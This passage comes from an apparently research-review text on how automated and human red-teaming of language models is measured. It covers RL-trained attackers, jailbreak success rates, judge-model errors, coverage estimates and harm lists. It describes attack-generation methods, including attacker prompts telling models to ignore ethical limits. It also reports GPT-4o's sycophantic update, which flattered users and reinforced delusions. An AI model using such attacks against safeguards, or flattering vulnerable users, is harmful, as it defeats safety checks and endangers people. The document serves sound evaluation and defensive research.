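Beutel and colleagues also separate an attack's goal from its method, but they use reinforcement learning. In the first step, a model produces many varied goals. It can derive them from Anthropic's collection or invent them from a couple of examples. Each goal comes with its own question for a judge model, such as whether the text urges daily exercise, and the reward is the probability that the judge answers yes.

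In the second step, the attacker learns to achieve the goals. It makes several attempts at each one and can see its earlier attempts. The researchers multiply the parts of the reward together, so that an attack has to do reasonably well on all of them:

- success, according to the judge;
- for the first attempt, similarity to a simple example attack for that goal, which keeps attacks on different goals apart;
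- for later attempts, difference from the most similar earlier attempt;
- length, because the attacker could otherwise make its attacks look different by adding irrelevant text.

Attempts at the same goal share a subject, so the researchers remove the part of each attack's numerical representation that reflects the goal before they compare styles. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later showed that an ordinary similarity score mainly measures the subject. In one of its comparisons, attacks with the same goal but different strategies had an average similarity of 0.65, while attacks with the same strategy but different goals averaged 0.35.

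Beutel and colleagues tested several attackers on GPT-4 Turbo, with the goal of producing unsafe content. For all three measures, higher is better:

| Method | Success | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning for success only | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty reward | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
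| Varied goals, without a reward for varied attempts | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Varied goals and a reward for varied styles | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method trades some success for much more variety, which is usually worthwhile. Its weakness is that half of the success reward came from a general filter for unsafe content, and the attackers mostly learned to set off that filter instead of pursuing their assigned goals. In the versions that made several attempts, only 3% of attacks achieved their assigned goal. A long and varied list of goals is therefore no evidence that the finished attacks cover those goals.

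The method worked better for instructions planted in outside text, where the goal-specific question was the only measure of success. The full method succeeded 35% of the time there, compared with 2% for prompting, and was nearly as diverse.

### What newer methods count as coverage

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 claim better coverage, but they count different things. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) counts cells in a grid like Rainbow Teaming's, with fourteen types of harm taken from Meta's Llama Guard filter. It trains several specialised attackers to fill the grid and reports a 27.63% improvement in coverage over earlier methods. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) searches over named strategies instead of the text of prompts. Its results are easier to interpret, but it searches a smaller space.

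Wei and colleagues use a much easier standard. They list six categories of threat and count a category as covered once one attack in it scores above a threshold. Their method found 47 weaknesses and covered all six categories, but six weaknesses, one in each category, would have given the same coverage.

Song and colleagues count distinct strategies that succeed, which is closer to what a tester wants to know. Their attacker earns extra reward for varied wording and for strategies that are rare in its current batch, but only when the attack is effective enough. Against three leading models, it found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the best rival. They counted strategies using a different list from the one used in training, which makes the result more convincing. But both lists are fixed, and an attack that matches no strategy on the training list earns no reward for its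 strategy, even if that strategy is new.

*PIPETTE* (2026) tests coverage against a separate set of attacks the attacker has not seen. In the earlier methods it examined, attackers could satisfy a reward for diversity by rewording a few strategies, and their coverage of the unseen attacks stopped improving during training. *PIPETTE* instead rewards successful attacks for using strategies missing from a record, which it updates during training so that the attacker can't keep earning the reward with the same discovery. This test is probably the most demanding of these standards, although it still depends on who assembled the separate set.

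Some newer work also brings human writing back into the cycle. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) builds the attacker's instructions from crowdsourced harmful requests and tactics. An earlier method combined such texts at random, whereas this one learns which combinations lead to attacks that are both varied and successful. Its attacks were more varied and more successful than those from random combination, but it can still combine only the requests and tactics that people supplied.

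## How success and coverage are measured

Most published claims about red-teaming are based on the attack success rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming language models and found that 66 reported it. Only 11 measured how much the attacks differed from one another, and the review's list of metrics does not include coverage. This gap makes it harder to decide whether models can replace people, because a model could easily have a higher success rate than people while covering less.

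### Two kinds of success rate

Success rate can be measured per attempt or per scenario. The per-attempt rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. The per-scenario rate is the share of test scenarios, each with one harmful goal, in which at least one attempt succeeded. If a tester makes ten attempts at each of 50 goals and succeeds exactly once on 20 of them, the per-attempt rate is 4% and the per-scenario rate is 40%.

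Extra attempts raise only the per-scenario rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and 98% in 400, although the attack itself is no better. A model can make an attempt with almost no time or effort, while a person needs several minutes, so per-scenario rates favour the automated attacker unless both sides get the same number of attempts. Both rates are valid, but the per-attempt rate is closer to what a casual user would meet, and the per-scenario rate is closer to what somebody with a script and some patience could do.

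The formula also assumes that every goal is equally hard, but the average success rate can be the same when some goals are much harder than others. Suppose 100 goals have an average success rate of 1% per attempt. If each goal has a 1% chance, 100 attempts at each will succeed on about 63 goals. If attempts at one goal always succeed and attempts at the other 99 never do, the same number of attempts will succeed on only one goal.

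Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, varied how randomly two Llama 2 models chose their words. The success rate per attempt stayed near 20% in all but the most random settings, but the success rate over 49 attempts rose with randomness, because more goals went from having almost no chance of success to having a small one.

The same researchers, all at Microsoft, re-examined a published comparison in which a new attack method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method had 392 responses to choose from for each goal, and the older one had only one. If each response had a 1% chance of success, 392 tries would give a 98% chance of at least one success. The researchers also sent a Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study, 50 times each, with no attack and with sampling set to be very random. At least one response counted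 as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attack methods in that study had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

Changing the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on 50 goals and found success rates of 64% for the first and 32% for the second. When they cut the first attack from five parallel searches to one and gave the second five responses per goal instead of one, the rates became 16% and 66%. They did not repeat the runs, so the exact figures are rough, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

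### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that both rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare. Comparing a per-attempt rate with a best-of-392 rate fails this condition, much like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate accurately measures what it is supposed to measure. The prompts must be real requests for something harmful, and the judge must apply the intended definition of success.

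The 160 requests just mentioned fail the first of these validity requirements. They include a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline, and two harmless. A high success rate on such requests is not evidence that a model is unsafe.

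In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), attacks raised the share of unsafe responses by 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 points in an earlier release. The report cautions against reading the smaller increase as an improvement in safety, because the models, starting prompts, attacks and evaluators had all changed.

A fair comparison of human and automated attackers would therefore need the same goals, the same version of the target, the same definition of success and a declared budget for each side. Chouldechova and colleagues say that red-teaming meant to find examples of bad behaviour does not need a success rate, since one reproducible failure proves that a weakness exists. Human testers do a good deal of this work, and a success rate reflects little of its value.

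A rate of zero is also hard to interpret, because a clean test provides useful evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result should change a developer's beliefs. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a model produces a certain harm once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. After 520 prompts with no harm, the probability of the worse rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. If both rates were ten times higher, 138 clean prompts would halve the odds of the worse rate.

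Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, also points out that a high success rate can be uninformative. An attacker that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models doesn't help tell them apart.

### How judge models err

A judge model can miss a real success or raise a false alarm over a failed attempt. If the true success rate is a, the judge will on average report

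(share of real successes caught) × a + (share of failures wrongly flagged) × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two target models, and the judge labels 80% of attacks correctly on each. On the first model, the judge correctly labels 76% of successful attacks but also labels 16% of failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, and the measured rate is 60%. The first model looks safer only because the judge makes different errors on it. The same thing could happen when comparing human-written and model-written attacks, so a developer has to check the judge's accuracy separately on each kind.

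Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters. They ran two attacks on two older Llama models, using all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, and then had eight evaluators score the same 2,080 responses. The evaluators were a list of refusal phrases, three classifiers, and GPT-4o with four different sets of instructions. Wan also labelled by hand the 1,040 responses to the weaker attack, and found 48 successes. Five of the evaluators compare with those labels as follows:

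| Evaluator | Success on Llama 2 | Success on Llama 3 | Successes missed | False alarms | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | | |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with written criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

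Agreement here is Cohen's kappa, where 0 again means no better than chance.

A plausible overall rate can conceal a very poor judge. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 58 responses, not far from the true 48, but only 13 of them were among the 48. It has no category for misinformation, and it flagged many refusals to requests about bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier mostly went wrong on fake news and fake reviews. A researcher using HarmBench would have concluded that Llama 2 was the weaker model, and one using OpenAI's filter that Llama 3 was, while the human labels show little difference. (The HarmBench gap does not survive a correction for multiple comparisons.)

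The measured success rate also depends on the cutoff. One version of the GPT-4o judge rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

Some of the disagreement is about what harm means. A model asked for fake news might write an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and add that it is false. Checking for the listed refusal phrases would count this as a success because the model didn't refuse, but a person may well judge the joke harmless. Only five of the 76 papers in the review developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

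The experiment is limited because it used English requests and old models, and because Wan's labels are one person's judgement, which members of a group that a response targets might not share. Still, judges may agree on most responses but disagree about most of the successes. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, nearly all of them failures. The other 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes.

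*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four judge models with 6,642 human labels and found that the models did only slightly better than chance. This result applies to hard cases, because people labeled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals. Having several judges vote would not solve the problem, since on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

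Making more attempts per scenario raises the chance of at least one false alarm, just as it raises the chance of at least one real success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts would report success in 39.5% of scenarios after 50 attempts at each, even if every attempt had failed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found a similar effect in real data. In one comparison, the attack that relied on sampling very many responses had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

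Nguyen and colleagues found that a set of translation-based attacks had a 96.0% success rate when responses were checked against a list of refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a judge model scored them. They inspected 50 responses from one target model, and in 31 of them the model had only translated the request back into English.

Training an attacker on a judge's scores makes the judge's mistakes a bigger problem, because the training rewards them as much as real successes. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a different evaluator for the final results where possible and checking it against independently assigned labels.

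### Three ways to measure diversity

Researchers often measure diversity by counting repeated words. The usual score, self-BLEU, compares the words or short phrases in each attack with those in the others. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) subtracts a single-word version of this score from one, so a higher number means less repetition. But word counts ignore meaning. "Tell the reader to exercise daily" and "Urge whoever sees this to work out each morning" share almost no words but test the same thing. "Write a joke about nurses" and "Write a joke about refugees" differ by one word and test for different harms.

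Text embeddings partly capture meaning, because an embedding model tends to give similar lists of numbers to texts with similar meanings. Tava used embeddings to track the average distance between attacks during training.

Wang and colleagues point out that a greater distance between attacks' embeddings does not necessarily mean the attacks differ in style or kind of harm. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that superficial edits can inflate the distances, so it replaces each attack's goal, names and account numbers with placeholders before measuring. The distances also depend on the embedding model. One small set of successful attacks in *AutoPI* had an average distance of 0.55 with one model and 0.64 with another.

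An average distance can also hide repetition. If a set of 100 attacks consists of two prompts, each copied 50 times, and the two prompts are 1 apart, the average distance between attacks is about 0.5. That is the same as for 100 attacks that each lie 0.5 from all the others.

The remaining approach is to sort successful attacks into kinds and count the kinds. This is closest to what a developer wants to know, but the count depends on how fine the categories are. The measurement can also become circular if the attacker searches with the same list of categories that the researchers use for scoring. *AutoPI* checks for this by also reporting embedding distances, which don't require a list. It also counts kinds in random subsets of equal size, because a larger collection usually contains more kinds.

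*ASPIRE* (2026) reports the chance that two randomly chosen findings belong to different categories. This chance is low when a campaign relies on one trick, but it barely rises when rare categories are added. If 100 findings are split evenly among four categories, the chance is 75%. Replacing one finding in each category with one from a different new category doubles the number of categories to eight but raises the chance only to 77%. *ASPIRE* acknowledges this weakness and reports a second measure as well.

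### A worked example of coverage

Suppose a developer runs two campaigns against the same target model, one with an attacker model and one with people. All the numbers here are invented:

| | Model campaign | Human campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 800 | 60 |
| Kinds of attack among them | 12 | 25 |
| Kinds seen only once | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated chance that the next success is a new kind | 0.25% | 20% |

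The model had more than thirteen times as many successes as people did, but people found about twice as many kinds. The difference in campaign size can't explain this, because any 60 of the model's successes would contain at most 12 kinds.

The last row uses the Good–Turing estimate, which is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of successes, or 2/800 for the model and 12/60 for the people. If many kinds have turned up only once, there are probably others of similar rarity that haven't turned up yet, but few are likely to be left if nearly every kind has turned up dozens of times.

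On these figures, another ten human successes should add roughly two new kinds, while another thousand from the model should add two or three at most. A kind counts as new if that campaign hadn't already found it, so some of the people's discoveries might already be among the model's twelve. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* also gives a quick estimate of the total number of kinds, which is the number found divided by one minus the Good–Turing figure. That gives about 31 for the people and 12 for the model. The estimate of 31 is probably too low, because the kinds still missing tend to be rarer than those already found.

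The model's low figure means that this attacker, with these instructions, would produce few new kinds if it continued, but the campaign may still have missed much of what real attackers do. For example, if an attacker model never writes in a certain dialect, weaknesses that appear only in that dialect have no effect on the estimate.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applies ecologists' methods for counting species to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many generated inputs to find faults. He states that the estimates cover only what remains undiscovered within the fuzzer's own search space. Estimates for human red-teamers have the same limit. *STAR* (2024) notes that they may gravitate towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, so a low estimate of what they have left to find wouldn't prove coverage either.

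The estimate also assumes that the successes are a random sample. Attackers that learn from earlier results and people who reuse templates both break this assumption. An attacker that narrowed to one trick during training will produce a low estimate even if the target has many other weaknesses. Böhme's results are mildly reassuring. A fuzzer that adapts to its own earlier results ran on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, and the estimates still became more accurate as the tests accumulated. But software can record exactly which path an input took through a program, whereas somebody has to decide whether two attacks are of the same kind.

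Judging errors distort this estimate especially badly because, as *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains, rare kinds carry almost all the information about those still unseen. If the judge had added five false alarms to the model campaign, and each looked like a separate kind, the estimate would be 7/805, or 0.87%, more than three times as high. A developer should therefore have someone check every kind seen only once, which in this example means reading 14 responses.

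### What each source finds alone

The totals do not show how many kinds the two campaigns share. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nine kinds appear in both:

| Found by | Number of kinds |
|---|---|
| People only | 16 |
| Models only | 3 |
| Both | 9 |

A developer who used only the model would have missed 16 of the 28 known kinds of weakness, and one who used only people would have missed three. A table like this is more useful than either success rate, provided that someone also checks how serious each kind is, because three serious weaknesses may matter more than 16 trivial ones.

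Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate how many species two observers have both missed. They estimate the total number of species by multiplying the two observers' totals and dividing by the overlap. Here that gives 25 × 12 / 9, or about 33 kinds, of which about five are still undiscovered. The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that every kind is equally easy to find. An attacker model that started from human-written seeds would probably share more kinds with people than an independent one, which would make the estimate too low.

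Published comparisons of this sort are not always between people and models. *ProbeLLM* (2026) mixed equal numbers of failures from an automated search and from existing benchmarks, then grouped similar failures. Only a small fraction of the groups contained failures from both sources, and many contained failures from the search alone.

Part of any such difference is due to chance. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) had language models look for security flaws in software and ran each model twice. Between 35% and 83% of all the flaws a model found turned up in both runs. In the invented table, the shared kinds make up 32% of the total, just below the 35% that two runs of the same model can produce. A developer should run each campaign at least twice before crediting a difference to human authorship.

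The table also has no row for real attackers. To add one, a developer would have to collect cases of actual abuse, sort them into the same kinds and count how many of those kinds each campaign found. Attacks that nobody has noticed or reported would still be missing.

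## Choosing which harms to look for, and missing new ones

Suppose a developer uses an attacker model to get advice on fraud from a target model. In one conversation, the target agrees with a user who claims to be a prophet. The judge model scores replies only against a description of fraud, so it gives this one a low score. The program then discards the conversation and the attacker moves on, although nobody decided that encouraging a delusion was acceptable.

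A human red-teamer with the same instructions would also look for fraud, but may find a reply disturbing for reasons the instructions don't mention, and can tell a colleague. This is probably the main advantage people have in choosing harms, and it depends on their having time to think about what they read and someone to tell. A crowdworker paid by the set has little reason to stop and think about a reply or to tell anyone about it.

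### Who decides what goes on the list

Most red-teaming starts from a harm category list, which fixes the kinds of harm a test looks for. The people who write these lists make many small decisions that later users never see. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed one practitioner who collected stigmas by asking people and reading papers, then kept those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Another sampled mostly requests about illegal activity because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious. A third considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published list, but that makes the dataset representative only if the list is complete.

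Filters also limit a search to a predefined list of harms. One practitioner used OpenAI's moderation filter and Meta's Llama Guard to search real conversations for attacks, so they could find only what those filters detect. None of the 22 practitioners had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming.

Testers can start without a list of harms. One interviewee collected real users' attempts to trick a chatbot and then sorted them into six types of risk, while another fixed 22 categories before testing began. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues point out that fixed categories may miss unexpected harms, while sorting afterwards can catch them but depends more on the sorter's judgement.

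Lists do help developers remember harms that somebody has already thought of. *CART* (2026), an automated testing system, arranges its tests in a grid of risks against nine capabilities of the target model and shows which combinations have few or no tests. But like Rainbow Teaming's grid, it doesn't reveal harms that have no row.

### How much the instructions change the result

Testers usually see all or part of the list in their instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, of which 38 used human red-teamers and 190 were automated. The instructions varied in thirteen ways, including their length, how specifically they named a harm, and whether they gave examples. Anthropic simply asked its crowdworkers to make the AI behave badly, while other organisers named one area of risk and divided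 it into subcategories. Some instructions did not explain what counted as harmful.

Instructions for people more often focused on a field the testers knew, such as medicine, and set limits on what they could do. Instructions for models typically assigned a role, told the model to ignore ethical limits and described the target harm in general terms. Even with vague instructions, an attacker model ends up looking for whatever the judge model rewards, so it is not necessarily freer than a person, who often judges the replies as well and can change their mind about what matters.

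Feffer and colleagues then used simulations to test the effect of instructions. They started with instructions from five human red-teaming exercises run by Anthropic, Meta, KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A model rewrote each set for three domains of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the target was the domain itself in the broadest version, loss of life in the next, and instructions for making a particular poison in the most specific.

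This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same attacker model wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them, and the researchers tried them all on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Some responses failed for technical reasons, leaving 20,812. A judge model scored these out of ten, and the researchers counted six or more as a success. About 17% of the attacks succeeded, with these differences:

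| Harm named in the instructions | Broadest | Narrower | Most specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

More specific instructions generally made the attacks on autonomy and physical safety less successful. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, attacks from the broadest instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with about 5% for the two narrower versions. The researchers suggest that naming a severe harm triggered refusals. If so, the higher rate for broad instructions may partly reflect attacks that sought milder harms, which the target was less likely to refuse.

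Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm, at 15.1% compared with 18.7% when they didn't. One possible explanation is that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a formal definition may provoke a refusal. The researchers controlled the domain and level of detail, but they did not add or remove examples and definitions themselves. Each of the five original sets either had these features or lacked them, and the sets differed in many other ways, so the evidence on examples and definitions is observational.

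The researchers also compared the effect of the domain of harm with that of the target model. Changing the domain typically multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and changing the target by about 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%. The choice of harm therefore mattered nearly as much as the choice of target, although estimates from three domains and five models are rough. The full statistical model explained only about 10% of the variation in outcomes. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a stronger model, first as the attacker and then as a target.

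Feffer and colleagues conclude that finding few harms in a domain is evidence about the instructions as well as the target, which follows from their results. They also argue that coverage is largely a design decision, because an exercise can't rule out harms that nobody was asked to look for. This is very likely true, but the simulations don't test it. All 45 sets of instructions named a harm, and the researchers measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of harm turned up. No people took part, so the study can't show whether human red-teamers stray further from their instructions than models do.

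### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of testers noticing something the tests did not measure comes from OpenAI. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, OpenAI had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on April 28 it began restoring an earlier version.

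OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Generally good, including on behaviour, but none of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by internal experts | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy |

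OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval had probably also helped cause the problem, because the update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. A trial that measured what users liked was therefore badly suited to catching the fault.

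OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But its pre-release checks did not yet cover these problems, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Flattery involves no malicious user, so tests built around attackers could easily miss it.

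Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, give a somewhat different account of the human warning. Three employees told them that, before the new version was released, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became a formal finding. But if the employees are right, the testers had identified the problem precisely, and the failure lay more in the decision to release the new version than in the testing. The reporters also note that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

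The case shows that people can notice a harm that a developer's automated tests have missed, but not how often they do. Testers' unease is a poor guide if they also feel it about many harmless updates, and companies rarely publish accounts of such false alarms. The case also doesn't show that automated testing was bound to fail. OpenAI's account describes no attacker model looking for sycophancy, and Anthropic's test suggests that a suitable check was feasible.

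The warning came from experienced staff who knew how the model was supposed to behave and were free to comment on anything. The users in the trial were also people, but their ratings were misleading, so the case doesn't show that people in general are better at noticing new harms. A developer that replaced its crowdworkers with an attacker model but kept such staff would lose less of its ability to notice new harms than one that replaced the staff and kept the crowdworkers.

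### How delusions and dependence got into the tests

OpenAI took years to include harm to emotionally vulnerable users in its standard tests, although several people foresaw that harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI employees were already worried in 2020 about Replika, an app built on the company's technology whose users often fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, later said that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She had asked OpenAI's model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

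The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard gave an early public warning that chatbots could be risky for people prone to delusions. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he had a gut feeling about this risk when he tried out ChatGPT and similar chatbots. He described the concern in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in August 2023, well before the harm became news. It was a hypothesis, and he had no cases to support it.

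In 2024, OpenAI gave outside red-teamers early access to a more humanlike voice mode. They thanked the chatbot more often and told it, when testing ended, that they would miss it, which was a hint that the product could make people attached to it. An attacker model could produce the same words, but they would not be evidence of attachment. That autumn, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Voice mode made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst social and mental outcomes, though this doesn't establish which caused which.

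The first large-scale signs of trouble came from users. In March 2025, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. The company's investigators were searching users' conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for anything like this.

Families and journalists then made the problem public. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions* summarises a *Rolling Stone* story about Reddit users whose relatives believed that a sentient AI had given them sacred missions. FlowingData's *When AI chatbots affect real relationships* quoted the story on May 7, 2025. One woman said her partner began using ChatGPT to organise a daily schedule and within weeks listened to it over her. By November, Hill, Valentino-DeVries and their colleagues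 had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

Tests followed later that year. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), published in September, simulated conversations of twelve steps, using scenarios based on existing reports, and found that models tended to reinforce delusions. By then OpenAI had some measurements of its own. Its post *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5, launched in August, gave fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. But according to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company did not add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models until October 27. *GPT-5 sensitive conversations*, an addendum to OpenAI's safety documentation, describes the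 new test sets.

That was about seven months after the emails and 26 months after Østergaard's editorial. Every early warning in this history came from people, whether staff, a psychiatrist, users or their relatives. Automated monitoring became useful once OpenAI had defined what to look for. The company then estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 people by Hill and Valentino-DeVries's calculation.

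By the same figure, a random group of 1,000 users would contain, on average, fewer than one such person, so testing before release could miss the problem. A human red team is normally much smaller, and its members know they are testing a product. They or an attacker model could have played a vulnerable user, but only if someone had thought of it.

Even after testers know about a harm, their early tests may capture it poorly. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier tests for delusions did not use real conversations between users and chatbots. Its own test takes 589 stretches of conversation from the transcripts of 18 people who reported psychological harm and has newer models write the next reply. In one comparison, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time when they saw only a short stretch and 41.1% when they also saw the 350 messages before it,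 an effect that a twelve-step simulation cannot show.

Real transcripts also have limits. The test's transcripts come from only eighteen people, and most of the chatbot messages in them came from GPT-4o, so the test may miss harms that newer models cause in other ways. The users' messages also stay the same whatever the model being tested replies, so a better answer early on can't change where the conversation goes.

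### Can models find harms that people missed?

An attacker model does not have to work from a list of harms. Beutel and colleagues had a model invent its own goals from a couple of examples. Models can also work through systems too large for a person to examine. *X-AgentRed* (2026) tests AI assistants that act through many online services. A model reads the description of each tool the assistant can use and works out what the tool does, what harm it could cause and what would have to happen first. This produced a map of 914 tools and 29,367 links between them. A person who spent one minute on each link would need about 489 hours. The program then starts from tools associated with a particular harm and traces the links backwards to find sequences of actions that could lead to it. Each cycle produces 50 candidate scenarios.

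This may well reveal dangerous combinations that no human tester had considered. But the search starts from a list of harms that the researchers compiled from four earlier sources. *X-AgentRed* is therefore better evidence that models can find new routes to known harms than that they can identify new harms. The same is true of *ProbeLLM*'s automated search. Existing benchmarks cover only some of what people know, so a group of failures missing from them isn't necessarily a new type of harm.

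Models have a clearer advantage in speed. Perez and colleagues showed that switching to a different harm may take only a new instruction and a new check on the replies. Once somebody at OpenAI had identified sycophancy as the problem, a model could probably have written thousands of test conversations within hours. *CART* can also run continuously, so a developer could add a new category and keep testing for it.

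However, writing prompts probably didn't cause OpenAI's seven-month delay. The company says it defines a problem, measures it and checks its definitions with outside experts before changing the model. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work on mental health, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable. Using a model to generate test cases quickly can't settle what a good reply to a delusional user would be when psychiatrists disagree.

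To find out whether models can anticipate new harms, researchers would have to compare a model's list with one that people wrote independently, then check which of the harms found on only one list turned out to be real. They could do this with past cases. For ChatGPT, they could describe the product to a model whose training data ended before Østergaard's editorial, ask it to rank the likely harms, and see how high it ranked delusion and dependence. Asking a current model would prove little, because its training data probably includes the news reports about delusions.

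How highly a model ranks a harm would matter more than whether it lists the harm at all, because a model can easily list a thousand possible harms, and some of them will eventually happen. OpenAI employees predicted harm to vulnerable users, but the company took years to add that harm to its standard tests.

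## How model-written abuse differs from the human kind

Once someone lists hate speech as a harm, a model can write thousands of examples of it in an afternoon. A filter trained on those examples still has to catch abuse written by people, who swear, misspell and insult each other in ways that a model trained to be polite may not reproduce. One way to test this is to have a model rewrite real abuse and see what changes.

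### What happened to real posts

In *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2024) used three models that are now old, Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral, to paraphrase about 30,000 English posts from Twitter, YouTube and Reddit. People had already marked each post as hateful or not and noted which groups it mentioned. The researchers chose paraphrasing partly because models often refuse to write hateful messages from scratch. Two annotators who knew both hate speech and model-written text then checked 3,500 examples by hand.

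A quarter of the first 500 texts were real posts, and the rest were written by models. The annotators identified the source correctly 88% of the time, only 13 points more than they would have scored by answering "model" every time. They recognised between 87% and 92% of the texts from each model, often because the wording was too polite. In one case, a model had turned a crude demand to stop into a request to "kindly halt this conduct".

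The other 3,000 examples were paraphrases, half of them based on hateful posts. Almost half of the 3,000 changed label, mostly from hateful to not hateful. In some cases, the model refused or described the post instead of rewriting it. That happened with 5% of Mixtral's texts and 14% of Llama 2's, so most of the label changes came from the models softening the posts. A few posts changed from not hateful to hateful, often because the model had turned sarcasm into a sincere statement.

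Over a third of the paraphrases also no longer mentioned the group named in the original. References to gender, race and sexuality disappeared most often, while references to religion and disability were more likely to remain. When a post named several identities, more than half of the paraphrases kept only one or none, so an attack on Black women could become a remark about women, or about no particular group.

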